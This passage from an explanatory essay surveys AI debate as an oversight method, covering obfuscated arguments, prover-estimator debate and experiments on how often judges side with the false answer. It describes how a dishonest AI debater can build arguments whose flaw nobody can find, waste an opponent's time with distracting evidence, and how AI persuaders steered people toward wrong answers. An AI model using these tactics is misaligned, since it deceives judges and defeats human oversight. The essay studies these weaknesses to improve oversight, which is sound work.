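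*Debate update*, a follow-up by Barnes and Christiano, described this as a general problem with what it calls obfuscated arguments, which are long and contain only a few flawed steps. Both debaters know that the conclusion is false, but neither knows where the flaws are. The honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong. If an argument has 1,024 steps and one flaw, and the honest debater has to guess which half to challenge each time the debate splits it in two, the chance of reaching the flaw is 1 in 1,024.

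Their simplest example concerns RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes. The honest debater shows that it has prime factors with a test that does not find them. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, because there are none below some number X and none above X. At least one of these claims must be false. But if the honest debater could always tell which one to challenge, they could keep narrowing the range until they found the factors, which is too hard for either debater.

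The dishonest debater can likewise claim that the honest proof must contain a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano did not think this trick would defeat debate, because the honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in the primality test would be much easier to find. They worried more about ordinary subjects, where the two kinds of argument look alike.

They also gave a method for making obfuscated arguments. The dishonest debater picks a relevant claim that is probably true if their answer is right and about 50 percent likely to be true if it is wrong. The debater uses this claim to support their answer, then defends the claim in the same way. If the answer is wrong and the claims are independent, the chance that ten such claims are all true is about 1 in 1,000. At least one is therefore almost certainly false, which gives the debater a false premise to build on, but nobody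 knows which one.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, someone could build an argument like this for every physics question they had studied. The honest arguments were no easier to trust. When they wrote out two of them in steps, each took around 30 steps to cover less than half of the argument. The honest side could often win on a step only if the judge was at least 99 percent sure of it, which is probably too much to expect.

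Counterintuitive truths are particularly affected when a judge cannot follow an expert's reasons. Barnes and Christiano pointed out that experts can be justifiably confident of many things without being able to write an argument that a layperson could check at every step. Their confidence may come from concepts and instincts built up over years. An expert who has to argue without relying on these may produce a long argument that a judge cannot easily distinguish from an obfuscated one.

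### Estimating instead of finding the flaw

In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate as a way around this problem. One AI model, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller claims. Another, the estimator, gives a probability for each one and does not have to say which is false. The prover then picks one of these claims and says whether its probability is too high or too low. The debate continues on that claim until it reaches something a person can judge.

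In the RSA example, the estimator might assign a 50 percent probability to each of the claims "no factors below X" and "no factors above X." Those estimates give the judge no reason to believe that the number has no factors. To win, the prover would have to show that one of the estimates is wrong, but the prover doesn't know where the factors are either. So a dishonest prover no longer gains anything from an argument whose flaw neither side can find.

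Brown-Cohen and his co-authors proved that an honest debater can win this game with about as much computing power as the opponent. The proof assumes that the argument is stable, meaning roughly that small errors in the estimates don't change the conclusion. A chain of 100 independent steps that must all hold is not stable. If each step has a 99.9 percent chance of holding, the whole chain has about a 90 percent chance, but if each step has a 99 percent chance, this falls to about 37 percent. The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano wrote out seem to have been similar to such a chain, so a truth whose only known argument is a long chain could still lose.

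## How often the false side wins when AI systems argue

A truth could lose a debate because its only proof is a long chain of reasoning. Experiments with AI advocates provide partial evidence of how often truths lose in practice. In most of these experiments, the researchers know the right answer to each question, so they can count how many judges end up on the false side.

### Debates over a hidden text

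Khan, Hughes and colleagues published an encouraging early result in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). The debaters were large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and they could quote from a text that the judge could not see. Debates between stronger models helped weaker judges more, and making the debaters more persuasive made the verdicts more accurate. In consultancy, where a single model argues for one answer, judges agreed more often with stronger consultants and became less accurate as a result.

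Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks the same year, using AI judges. When the debaters had no text hidden from the judge, debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* later found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

The hidden text probably explains part of the early success, because an honest debater who quotes from it gives the judge a fact the judge lacked. In the Monty Hall problem, the judge already has all the facts and still prefers the wrong answer.

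### Human judges and unfamiliar science

Carro and colleagues tested debate without a hidden text. They picked ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about, such as mirror-image molecules and controlled nuclear fusion, and wrote ten pairs of statements about each. In one pair about supersonic aircraft, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which held back an existing market. The false one was that the country supported exploratory research but moved on after concluding that commercial supersonic flight was not viable.

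Each judge first chose between two general claims, in this case that humans have or have not built aircraft that can reliably reach the speed of sound. The judge then chose between the two specific statements, read a debate about them and chose again.

The study had 507 human judges, but its main result comes from 92 of them. Before the debate, 38 of the 92 (41.3 percent) were right, and afterwards 53 (57.6 percent) were. Nineteen judges switched from the false answer to the true one, and four switched the other way. The truth therefore won on all three scores: the final verdict (53 to 39), the conversion rate (35 percent of those who began wrong, against 11 percent of those who began right), and the net flow (15 people toward the truth).

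Talking to a consultant did not make people more accurate. Of 80 other people, 41 were right before the conversation and 39 afterwards, although their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Those totals combine people whose consultant argued for the truth with people whose consultant argued for the error, so they do not show which consultants were more persuasive.

### Judges who began with a false belief

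We can use the general beliefs to look separately at people who were likely to find the truth surprising. Another 232 people read the same kind of debate and gave a verdict before discussing it with others. The table combines them with the original 92, using counts calculated from the published percentages.

| General belief | Right before debate | Right after debate | Moved to the truth | Moved to the error |
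|---|---|---|---|---|
| True (181 people) | 117 | 127 | 24 of 64 (38%) | 14 of 117 (12%) |
| False (143 people) | 40 | 63 | 34 of 103 (33%) | 11 of 40 (28%) |

The argument for the true answer was clearly more persuasive among people whose general belief was true. Among people whose general belief was false, 72 percent rejected the truth before the debate, and the false side still won the final verdict by 80 to 63.

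Their conversion rates were also close enough that the difference could be chance. A net 23 people moved toward the truth, but the net flow would have been about 20 even if everyone in this group had been equally likely to switch. These numbers are little evidence that the true case was more persuasive to the people it surprised.

That may make debate look slightly worse than it is, because many of the 40 who picked the true statement despite their general belief had probably guessed, and guesses are easy to abandon.

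Carro and her co-authors required each debater to stay consistent with one of the general claims, which probably made the false side easier to beat. The advocate of the false statement about American policy had to argue that nobody had developed reliable supersonic aircraft, and the opponent could answer with Concorde, which carried passengers from 1976. The advocate might have done better if the rules had allowed a smaller lie.

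Combining several judges helped on average. When the researchers grouped people in threes and took a majority vote, accuracy rose from 43 percent before the debate to 63 percent after it. When confident votes counted for more, it rose from 46 to 65 percent. But in groups where most members had a false general belief, the majority was right only 42 percent of the time after the debate. Voting cancels individual mistakes but not mistakes that most voters share. Talking in small groups barely changed accuracy, which was 63 percent beforehand and 62 percent afterwards.

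### COVID-19 claims

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* studied 68 human judges with stronger opinions, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half with sceptical ones. The judges assessed factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued both sides and could cite reference sources.

Debate raised accuracy from 64 to 71 percent among mainstream judges and from 62 to 69 percent among sceptical ones. The figures in the paper's abstract, 15.2 and 4.7 percentage points, are debate's leads over consultancy. They differ more between the two groups because consultancy lowered mainstream judges' accuracy from 63 to 56 percent but raised sceptical judges' accuracy from 59 to 64 percent.

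The consultancy sessions can also be scored as a both-sides test. Judges believed the truth in 84 percent of sessions where the consultant argued for it, and believed the error in 63 percent of sessions where the consultant argued for the error. The agent score difference therefore favours the truth by about 0.29, even though judges were right in only 60 percent of sessions overall.

| Judges | Believed the truth when the consultant argued for it | Believed the error when the consultant argued for it |
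|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 86% | 71% |
| Sceptical | 82% | 53% |

The true side had a larger advantage among sceptical judges, mainly because arguments for the false side persuaded them less. Perhaps people who distrust official advice are also slower to trust an AI adviser.

Consultants arguing for a false answer persuaded judges who had started with the right one in 51 percent of sessions. Those arguing for the truth did better, persuading judges who had started out wrong in 75 percent.

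Confidence seems to have made errors harder to correct. Among judges who started out wrong, debate changed the minds of 62 percent of those with low confidence but only 33 percent of those with high confidence. Confidence made little difference on the Paul and Linda puzzle, whose answer anyone can prove. A COVID-19 claim, by contrast, depends on studies that the judge has to take partly on trust.

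The study also included claims about climate change, but only AI judges assessed those.

### The same AI on the right side and the wrong side

In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet chat with people taking a ten-question quiz. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the model to steer the quiz taker toward the right answer or the wrong one. Other quiz takers chatted with human persuaders, who earned money for succeeding.

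| Persuader | Quiz taker chose the right answer when steered toward it | Quiz taker chose the wrong answer when steered toward it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 88.6% | 45.7% |
| Paid humans | 85.1% | 35.4% |

Both the AI and the humans persuaded people much more often when arguing for right answers than for wrong ones. But the AI's advantage over humans was about 3 percentage points for right answers and 10 for wrong ones. Dividing each persuader's success rate for right answers by its rate for wrong ones gives a likelihood ratio of 1.9 for the AI and 2.4 for the humans. Agreement with the AI was therefore weaker evidence that an answer was right than agreement with a human.

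Some people would have chosen the same answer without any persuasion, so these ratios do not measure only the effect of the arguments. They also combine trivia, forecasting questions and what the researchers called "illusion" questions, so they do not show how the AI did when the intuitive answer was wrong.

In *Beyond Detection* (2025), Han, Ma and colleagues built a system in which two teams of AI agents debate whether a claim is true and AI judges pick the winner. They tested it on 448 claims that the fact-checking website Snopes had investigated. The false side won 99 of the debates, or 22 percent.

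The researchers then showed one group of people some of these claims with the AI's verdict and the debate behind it. Other groups saw the claims alone, with the Snopes article, or with both explanations. The table gives the percentage of correct judgments.

| What people saw | False claims, AI right | True claims, AI right | False claims, AI wrong | True claims, AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 63.6 | 67.4 | 59.6 | 68.8 |
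| AI explanation | 80.4 | 81.2 | 42.0 | 52.0 |
| Snopes article | 85.6 | 88.8 | 81.2 | 82.8 |
| Both | 88.0 | 92.4 | 68.0 | 75.6 |

A correct AI explanation raised accuracy by 14 to 17 points, and a wrong one lowered it by 17 to 18. The right and wrong verdicts were about different claims, so these results are not evidence that the AI is equally persuasive on either side of a question.

The bottom row is closer to a both-sides test. There, when the AI was wrong, people read its argument for the wrong answer alongside a professional's argument for the right one. Their final verdicts favored the truth by 68 to 32 on the false claims and 76 to 24 on the true ones, although AI judges had picked the false side in all of these debates. But the advocates were not equally able, since one was a human expert.

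### When judges know which answer the AI prefers

Judges may not treat the two cases equally if they know which one the AI believes. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) studied this by asking 192 people questions about law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each person answered four two-option questions and could discuss them with an AI model. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer was right on exactly three of the four, and told people that the model was usually but not always correct.

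Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers. Their final accuracy was 73 percent, compared with 69 percent for the rest, but the arguments had no statistically significant effect on how much accuracy improved. When asked directly, the model was right 75 percent of the time, so most people would have done at least as well by always accepting its answer.

Reading both arguments made people defer less to the model. Talking to the model multiplied the odds that people gave its preferred answer by about 5 if they had not read both arguments, and by about 3 if they had. People who had read both were also more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. This last result comes from an unplanned analysis, but it is what one would hope to see from a both-sides test. If an AI believes a plausible error, judges who know its opinion may not consider the other side fairly,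 so testers should probably hide that opinion from them.

### The advocate's beliefs and skill

A debater's own opinion can also affect the arguments it makes. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, models debated 145 moral and opinion questions with no agreed answers, and won more often when arguing for their own views. But when another model compared individual arguments without knowing what the writers believed, it rated those that went against the writer's views as clearer and more relevant.

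The study's explanation is that lying takes effort, which may produce more elaborate arguments. But the better-rated argument did not always win, so ratings of argument quality are not a reliable substitute for verdicts.

If the AI knows a counterintuitive truth, its belief probably strengthens the side arguing for it. If the AI believes the plausible error instead, having the same model argue both sides may give the error a small advantage.

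The AI judge in these experiments chose the same side of a question in 78 to 86 percent of repeated trials, even though different models were arguing. It seems to have favored one side on most questions regardless of the debate.

The advocate's skill can strongly affect which side wins. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, Suttle and Lillis (2026) took 15 appeal cases on which the real judges had disagreed and had four AI models write arguments for each side. They assigned the models to sides at random, so each model would have won half the time if the quality of the advocacy had no effect on the judge. Across 20 AI judge set-ups, the stronger advocate typically won between 58 and 71 percent of cases. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63 and just over 90 percent.

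An advantage of this size could reverse a result. Suppose a truth would win 60 percent of verdicts if the advocates were equally skilled, but the advocate for the false answer is good enough to win 71 percent of evenly balanced cases. If the two effects multiply the odds, the truth would win only about 38 percent of verdicts.

A judge that is hard to sway can still be a bad one. Suttle and Lillis point out that a judge that cannot tell strong arguments from weak ones and picks at random would also give every advocate half the wins.

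### AI judges in discussion

AI judges are cheaper than people, so testers might prefer them. Carro and colleagues used instructions to give AI judges true or false general beliefs, then had them read the same debates. For Claude Sonnet 4, debate reinforced the belief it was given. Accuracy rose from 91 to 93 percent among judges with true beliefs and fell from 13 to 8 percent among those with false ones, though neither change was statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro did better when it started with false beliefs, rising from 4 to 20 percent.

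For some small models, the order of the arguments mattered more than which one was true. With no belief supplied, Gemma-3-4b was right 68 percent of the time when the true argument came first and 27 percent when it came second.

The researchers also put three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on a panel, giving two of them one general belief and the third the opposite one. The judges read a debate and then discussed it. Minority judges who had the right answer gave it up 25.8 percent of the time, while those who had the wrong answer switched to the right one 17.7 percent of the time. Panels of seven, split four to three, showed a similar gap, with rates of 16.5 and 8.6 percent.

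Carro and her co-authors suggested that the gap may exist because false views are more persuasive, or because judges with false beliefs held them more firmly, even though the researchers instilled both kinds of belief in the same way. Lower confidence does not seem to explain the gap, because minority judges with true beliefs reported more confidence than those with false ones.

The gap may also be chance. No test comparing the two kinds of minority judge in the three-judge panels was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests (the lowest p-value was 0.22). The instructions may have affected the result too, since judges were told to answer from an assigned point of view but to change their minds if the debate gave them good enough reason.

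The pattern reversed in mixed panels, which combined different models with different invented backgrounds. In panels of three, minority judges gave up the truth 18.7 percent of the time and adopted it 25.8 percent of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 11.1 and 27.8 percent. Only the reversal in the larger panels was statistically significant after correction.

This reversal slightly favours the second explanation. The false beliefs took hold least in the mixed panels, which were already more accurate than the uniform ones before the debate. Judges who only half accept a false belief should find it easier to abandon. If falsehoods were simply more persuasive, they should do well in mixed panels too.

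The evidence that the judges conformed is much stronger. In uniform panels of three, 25 percent of judges in the minority after the debate changed their answer during discussion, compared with 8 percent of those in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, 54 percent of the minority and 5 percent of the majority changed. A lone student who solved the Paul and Linda puzzle could win over a group by proving the answer, but an AI judge who was right about fusion research had no comparable proof to show the others.

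### Why the averages hide the cases that matter

The experiments with human judges provide limited evidence about counterintuitive truths because, on most of the questions, about half the judges or more favored the true answer at the start.

| Experiment | Right before or without any argument |
|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, people who read a debate | 48% |
| Recchia and colleagues | 55% |
| *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, debate sessions | 63% |
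| Han and colleagues, claims shown alone | 60% to 69% |

The researchers had good reasons for choosing questions like these. Carro and her co-authors, for example, needed judges on both sides and looked for unfamiliar topics. But the truth about an unfamiliar topic doesn't necessarily sound wrong. Someone who has never heard of mirror molecules may have no strong intuition about them. The *Thinking Physics* questions came closer to testing counterintuitive truths, but nobody counted how often the false side won those debates.

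The true case can have a large average advantage even if the false case wins on every counterintuitive question. Suppose a test has 80 ordinary questions and 20 counterintuitive ones. On each ordinary question, the true case persuades 85 percent of judges and the false case 40 percent. On each counterintuitive question, the true case persuades 35 percent and the false case 70 percent. Averaged over all 100 questions, the true case persuades 75 percent and the false case 46 percent.

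Splitting judges by their general beliefs only partly solves this problem. Even to judges with a false general belief, some specific truths probably sounded natural and others absurd, and the results average both kinds together.

### Scoring each question separately

A researcher could settle the matter by analysing the results question by question.

1. Ask a separate group of people each question without any arguments, and record the share who get it right. This measures how counterintuitive the answer is. The people should not also serve as judges, because a question that a group gets wrong partly by bad luck will tend to look better the second time even if the arguments do nothing.
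2. Have the same AI model argue both answers to every question, in consultancies and in debates, and vary the speaking order. Give each version to new judges.
3. For each question, compare how often the true case and the false case persuade, and plot the difference against the share who were right without arguments. The point where the truth's advantage disappears shows how counterintuitive an answer can be before the test starts to reject it.
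4. Estimate how many questions the false side really wins, allowing for chance. If a truth would win over 60 percent of all judges, a panel of ten would still give the false side a majority about one time in six.

The last step requires many judges. For each question, a researcher would need about 90 people to hear each case to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that one case persuades 70 percent of people and the other 50 percent. In the Carro experiments, 324 people judged the statement they had read a debate about, but they were spread over 100 pairs of statements, or about three people per pair.

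AI judges made more than 75,000 decisions in the same study, an average of about 750 per pair. The researchers have published their data, so someone could already analyze these decisions question by question. Repeated decisions by the same model would provide much less evidence than the same number of decisions by different people, and the results might not apply to human judges.

The questions should also vary in how easily a judge can check the answer, from the bat-and-ball problem to the claim about Lima and Miami. If the false side wins mainly when judges have no way to check the answer, a tester could solve much of the problem by giving them a way to check it.

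## Would the test reject true insights from superhuman AI?

An AI system far more capable than its judges will sometimes make claims that they have no way to check. If such a claim also sounds wrong, a both-sides persuasion test may reject it even though it is true. The argument for this worry has four premises:

1. Some truths that an AI finds will contradict what its judges believe.
2. The judges cannot follow the reasons for some of these truths in the time they have.
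3. For some of the truths they cannot follow, a plausible error is easier to argue.
4. The test credits a claim only if its case persuades better than its rival's.

It follows that the test rejects some truths. This is a weak claim, because a single example would prove it, and the disease problem may be one. A tester needs to know how often the test rejects truths, which depends on how common each step is.

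### Truths that experts did not expect

In 2026, AI systems produced several mathematical results that contradicted what many experts believed. One concerns ω, the exponent of matrix multiplication. Multiplying two n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^ω arithmetic operations. The schoolbook method gives an exponent of 3, and decades of work had lowered the best known exponent to about 2.371. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) explains that many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In November, OpenAI published a proof that it is exactly 9/4.

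In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson writes that he had often heard colleagues express "extreme confidence" that the answer was 2. He doubted them but had no strong argument for a higher number. Their confidence seems to have rested partly on taste. Quanta Magazine's *Matrix Multiplication Inches Closer to Mythic Goal* (2021) reported that opinions on the matter came down to "a sense of how the world should be."

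Paul Erdős, who also refused to believe the Monty Hall answer, asked how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Mathematicians had long believed that arrangements based on a square grid gave essentially the most such pairs, but OpenAI announced that one of its models had found an infinite family of better arrangements. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Erdős offered $300 in 1982 for a proof or disproof of his proposed limit, and later $500.

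The Jacobian conjecture held that if a map built from polynomials can be reversed near every point, in a certain precise sense, then it can be reversed as a whole. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, used the company's Fable model to find a counterexample in three dimensions. Opinion on this conjecture was probably less settled. But *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) recounts that when a blogger asked Claude soon afterwards whether mathematicians had believed it, Claude replied that nobody had found a counterexample. Claude also asked for a source, so the exchange shows what an AI judge may initially believe, but not whether an argument could persuade it otherwise.

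So the first premise is hard to deny, at least in mathematics. However, none of these truths had to win a persuasion contest. Alpöge announced the counterexample in a casual social media post, and Monash Lens used its wording as a headline, *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. The map sends three different points, (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2), to the same place, so it has no inverse. A short calculation confirms that it meets the conjecture's conditions. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the counterexample with proof-checking software the same day.

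Finding the map was much harder than checking it. The mathematician Terence Tao pointed out in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026) that a map of this degree would ordinarily have to satisfy 1,299 equations, while a general polynomial of that degree has only 120 adjustable coefficients, so a brute-force search was very unlikely to succeed. But for a judge who knows some algebra, the counterexample is about as demonstrable as the bat-and-ball answer, and a both-sides test would very likely pass it.

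### Reasons that take too long to follow

The proof that ω is 9/4 runs to 111 pages and depends on other new manuscripts. In outline, it shows that anyone with a faster algorithm could repeatedly shrink a certain kind of network until it was smaller than a separate theorem allows. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem*, nobody at OpenAI, which published the proof, noticed that the paper contained a second major result until two outside mathematicians pointed it out.

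People can rely on the main theorem because software has checked it. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) describes how an outside group rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through two separate checking programs. Maier notes that OpenAI withdrew three other manuscripts from the same collection, none of them formally checked, after a sign error came to light. A judge who had only the arguments, without a formal check, might have found those manuscripts as convincing as the proof of the main theorem.

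Some reasons become easier to follow with time. A day after the Jacobian announcement, Tao published a post that explained most of what had looked like a miracle. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. A typical cubic splits back into such a pair in three ways, so the multiplication cannot be reversed as a whole. But if the linear and quadratic factors share no root, it is still clear which factor is which after a small change to the cubic, so the multiplication can be reversed locally. The last step, fitting this into ordinary three-dimensional space, still relied on a calculation for which Tao had no fully satisfying geometric reason.

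The faster method behind the upper bound of 9/4 also became easier to understand. OpenAI released it on 2 October, and by the end of the month Shpilka (2026) had explained it for other specialists in *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent 9/4 (and an explicit algorithm)*.

A very capable AI might write such explanations itself, making some of its discoveries demonstrable from the start. This is probably the best reason to doubt that the second premise will often apply. But whoever argues for the false answer can use the same skill. In the quiz experiment by Liu and colleagues, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was larger for wrong answers than for right ones.

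### Experts who marked right answers wrong

Specialists can also misjudge an AI's answer in their own field. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems collected from experts who had already solved them. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less, and someone from a neighbouring specialty much longer. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 49 right.

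Astra's score looked lower at first because Chandra and colleagues had marked several more of its answers wrong. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. Once the experts had corrected these errors, all of those answers turned out to be right.

Nobody ran a both-sides test on any of those problems, so we don't know which answer would have won. The expert's original solution would have made a good rival, because a respected specialist would have defended it sincerely and few judges could have found the mistake in a few minutes. The experts accepted the correction once they had reworked the problem, which suggests that the obstacle was time rather than stubbornness.

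Judges should not simply defer to the AI. Without web search, Astra failed on three more problems and wrongly declared two of them impossible. To a judge, a false claim of impossibility would look much like a surprising insight.

### When the plausible error has the easier case

Suppose someone had held a both-sides test on ω in October 2026, after the upper bound of 9/4 and before the proof that nothing lower is possible. The advocate for 2 could have pointed out that the record had been falling for more than fifty years, that it had just fallen again, and that no known result ruled out an exponent of 2. The advocate for 9/4 could have cited a proof that the newest method can go no lower. The advocate for 2 could have replied that researchers had run into the limits of earlier methods too, including a dead end that Quanta Magazine described in 2021. Judges who already expected 2 would probably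 have kept that view, which would not have been unreasonable on the evidence then available.

*(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) uses a simple mathematical model to work out when the truth loses. In the model, the answer to a question depends on a set of facts. For N rounds, two debaters take turns revealing one fact each to a judge, who updates correctly on each one. The debaters never lie about a fact, because the judge could check it and penalise them.

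The truth wins if the answer depends on at most N facts, because the honest debater can reveal all of them without help. With N + 1 facts, the judge's error can reach its maximum.

A single missing round can matter a lot on "unfair questions". Suppose an answer is true only if ten separate facts all hold, and they do. The honest debater must show all ten, while the opponent only has to avoid mentioning them. If the honest debater has time to show seven, and the judge gives each of the other three an even chance, the judge ends up believing the truth with probability (1/2)^3, or about 12 percent. If the judge thinks the missing facts are very unlikely, even showing nine of the ten may not be enough.

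The opponent can also use up the honest debater's time. Kovařík and Carey describe distracting evidence, in which a debater reveals an obscure fact that seems to refute the other side but has an equally obscure rebuttal. The honest debater must spend one or more turns supplying the rebuttal. If this happens enough times, the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression, which is wrong when the truth is counterintuitive.

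The main model assumes that the judge starts with accurate beliefs about how likely each fact is, which favors debate. Kovařík and Carey note that the worst-case failures they found might become normal with a biased judge. A judge who finds a truth counterintuitive has this kind of bias.

The test is less likely to reject a true insight when many independent pieces of evidence each count for a little, because the debate can get close to the truth before anyone has mentioned them all. The danger is greatest for conclusions that fail if one step is missing, which includes most long proofs. Obfuscated arguments add to the danger, because the honest debater may not know which step of the false case to attack.

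So the third premise holds for some questions and some time limits. There is also a little evidence that it holds in practice. In experiments by Carro and colleagues, the false side still won the final verdict among people whose general belief was false, even after a debate.

The fourth premise is true by definition, but which answer "persuades better" depends on how the tester scores persuasion. A tester who counts how many judges change their minds, instead of counting final verdicts, would reject fewer truths like the answer to the Paul and Linda puzzle. However, judges who cannot follow the reasons for a true answer may not change their minds either.

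### Fields where nobody can check the answer

Many questions have no proof that software could check and no experiment that would settle them soon. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied one such question in *TASTE*: which of two AI safety research proposals is better. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals and asked ten researchers with six months to four years of experience to score them from 1 to 5.

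The researchers' first judgments agreed only 53 percent of the time, about the rate expected by chance. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion alone did not improve agreement with researchers outside the pair, which was 49 percent afterwards. That agreement reached 68 percent only among judgments a researcher held with strong confidence. For the final set of 92 comparisons, Baig and colleagues also required a large gap between the two scores, and estimated that an experienced researcher would agree with the chosen answer 77 percent of the time. The best AI model agreed with it 60 percent of the time.

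The recorded discussions show why talking did not settle more disagreements. In 17 percent of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, which a conversation can easily fix. But 23 percent of disagreements came from different expectations about the world, such as how future AI systems will behave, and another 21 percent came from weighing importance, novelty and the chance of success differently, so the researcher who loses such an argument may still be right.

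A commenter on a forum post about *TASTE* objected that the researchers had only about ten minutes per proposal. The schedule did allow just six minutes for reading and four for discussion. More time might well have raised agreement, but testers who use busy experts to judge many AI claims are likely to face the same limit.

The study uses experts' preferences as the correct answers because nothing better was available. If an AI noticed that a dull-looking proposal would matter enormously, choosing it would count as a mistake. Keeping only comparisons on which one researcher was confident and others tended to agree makes the measurements more consistent, but it probably removes some cases where one person saw something the others missed. The study therefore shows how weak experts' shared judgment can be when they have nothing to check, but not how many good insights they reject.

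### How many truths the test would reject

Some invented numbers help to show what is at stake. Assume that half of the AI's claims are true. Demonstrable truths pass the test 90 percent of the time, other truths 30 percent, and falsehoods 20 percent. If d is the share of truths that are demonstrable, the test rejects this share of all truths:

0.1 × d + 0.7 × (1 − d)

The table shows the results for 100 true claims and 100 false ones.

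| | Half of truths demonstrable | A tenth of truths demonstrable |
|---|---|---|
| True claims that pass | 60 | 36 |
| True claims that fail | 40 | 64 |
| False claims that pass | 20 | 20 |
| False claims that fail | 80 | 80 |
| Chance that a passed claim is true | 75% | 64% |
| Chance that a failed claim is true | 33% | 44% |

When only a tenth of truths are demonstrable, the test rejects 64 percent of all truths, and learning that a claim failed lowers its chance of being true only from 50 to 44 percent. As AI systems take on harder questions, the share of truths that are demonstrable, d, will probably fall unless the systems' explanations also improve.

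The averages don't show how much the result depends on the kind of claim. Some claims, such as a counterexample, would be easy for an advocate to demonstrate if they were true. When one of these fails the test, its chance of being true drops to 11 percent (10 true claims fail for every 80 false ones). Failure leaves the chance at 47 percent (70 for every 80) for a claim that would be hard to argue even if it were true. The tester should therefore identify the kind of claim before interpreting the result.

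The 30 percent figure matters most and has the least evidence behind it. If hard-to-argue truths passed only 10 percent of the time, less often than falsehoods, failing the test would slightly raise the chance that such a claim was true, to 53 percent.

Some AI judges currently make the opposite mistake and accept weak ideas. *SoundnessBench* (2026) tested whether AI models could tell sound research proposals from weak ones. On 327 proposals labeled by experts, the models approved an average of 91 percent of the sound ones, but also 65 percent of the weak ones. With aggressive instructions, they caught about 85 percent of the weak proposals, but their overall score rose only from 48.7 to 56.6 percent, so they were probably rejecting many more sound proposals too. The models judged each proposal without hearing a rival case, so these rates can't replace the assumed ones. They do suggest that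 trading false acceptances for false rejections is fairly easy, and that reducing both is much harder.

### Is surprise a good reason to reject a claim?

Assuming that half of the claims are true may be too generous when the claims are surprising. In 2015, the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of researchers, reported on its attempt to repeat 100 psychology studies. The more surprising a study's original result, the less likely it was to be replicated. On this view, a test should reject surprising claims more often than unsurprising ones.

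The reply has some merit. Suppose a tenth of the claims are true, and a tenth of those truths are demonstrable. Out of 1,000 claims, 784 fail the test, and 64 of these (8 percent) are true. The other 216 pass, but only 36 of them (17 percent) are true. A tester who doubts claims because they are surprising should therefore also doubt the ones that pass. A failed claim is likely to be false mostly because few of the claims were true to begin with, and failing the test raises that likelihood only from 90 to 92 percent.

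Testers also risk counting the same doubt twice if they mark a claim down for being surprising. If the judges found the claim surprising, their disbelief has already lowered the final verdict.

How much surprise should count depends on who is making the claim. Suppose that 5 percent of an AI's true claims surprise experts, and 50 percent of its false ones do. If the AI is right 60 percent of the time, a surprising claim from it is true with probability 13 percent:

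(0.60 × 0.05) / (0.60 × 0.05 + 0.40 × 0.50) ≈ 0.13

If the AI is right 98 percent of the time, as Astra was on the physics problems, the same calculation gives 83 percent. The percentages for surprise are invented, but the psychology studies do seem to be a reasonable guide to surprising claims when the source is often wrong, and a poor guide when it is almost always right. To use this distinction, we would need to know how reliable an AI is on questions that nobody can check, which is the original problem.

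### Recording a failure as "no verdict"

A tester could avoid many of these errors by not treating failure as proof that a claim is false. Under the assumed numbers, a claim that fails the test is true between a third and almost half of the time, so "no verdict" describes the result much better than "false". Kovařík and Carey mention a similar option, in which the judge may ignore a suspicious or uninformative debate.

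They also offer two ways to recognise such a debate. One is to reverse the speaking order. If that changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth. The AI judges that Baig and colleagues tested would often have failed this check, since swapping the order of two proposals moved their stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points.

The tester can also work out whether unmentioned evidence could reverse the outcome. Suppose the question depends on at most 30 independent pieces of evidence, and the debaters have used 20, each presenting theirs from strongest to weakest. If neither debater's last piece multiplied the odds by more than 1.1, the remaining ten can multiply them by at most 1.1^10, or about 2.6. A judge who favours the false answer by 4 to 1 would still favour it after hearing everything, but one who favours it by 2 to 1 might not, so in that case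 the tester should record no verdict. Real arguments are seldom this simple, but it is still useful to ask what the judge has not yet heard.

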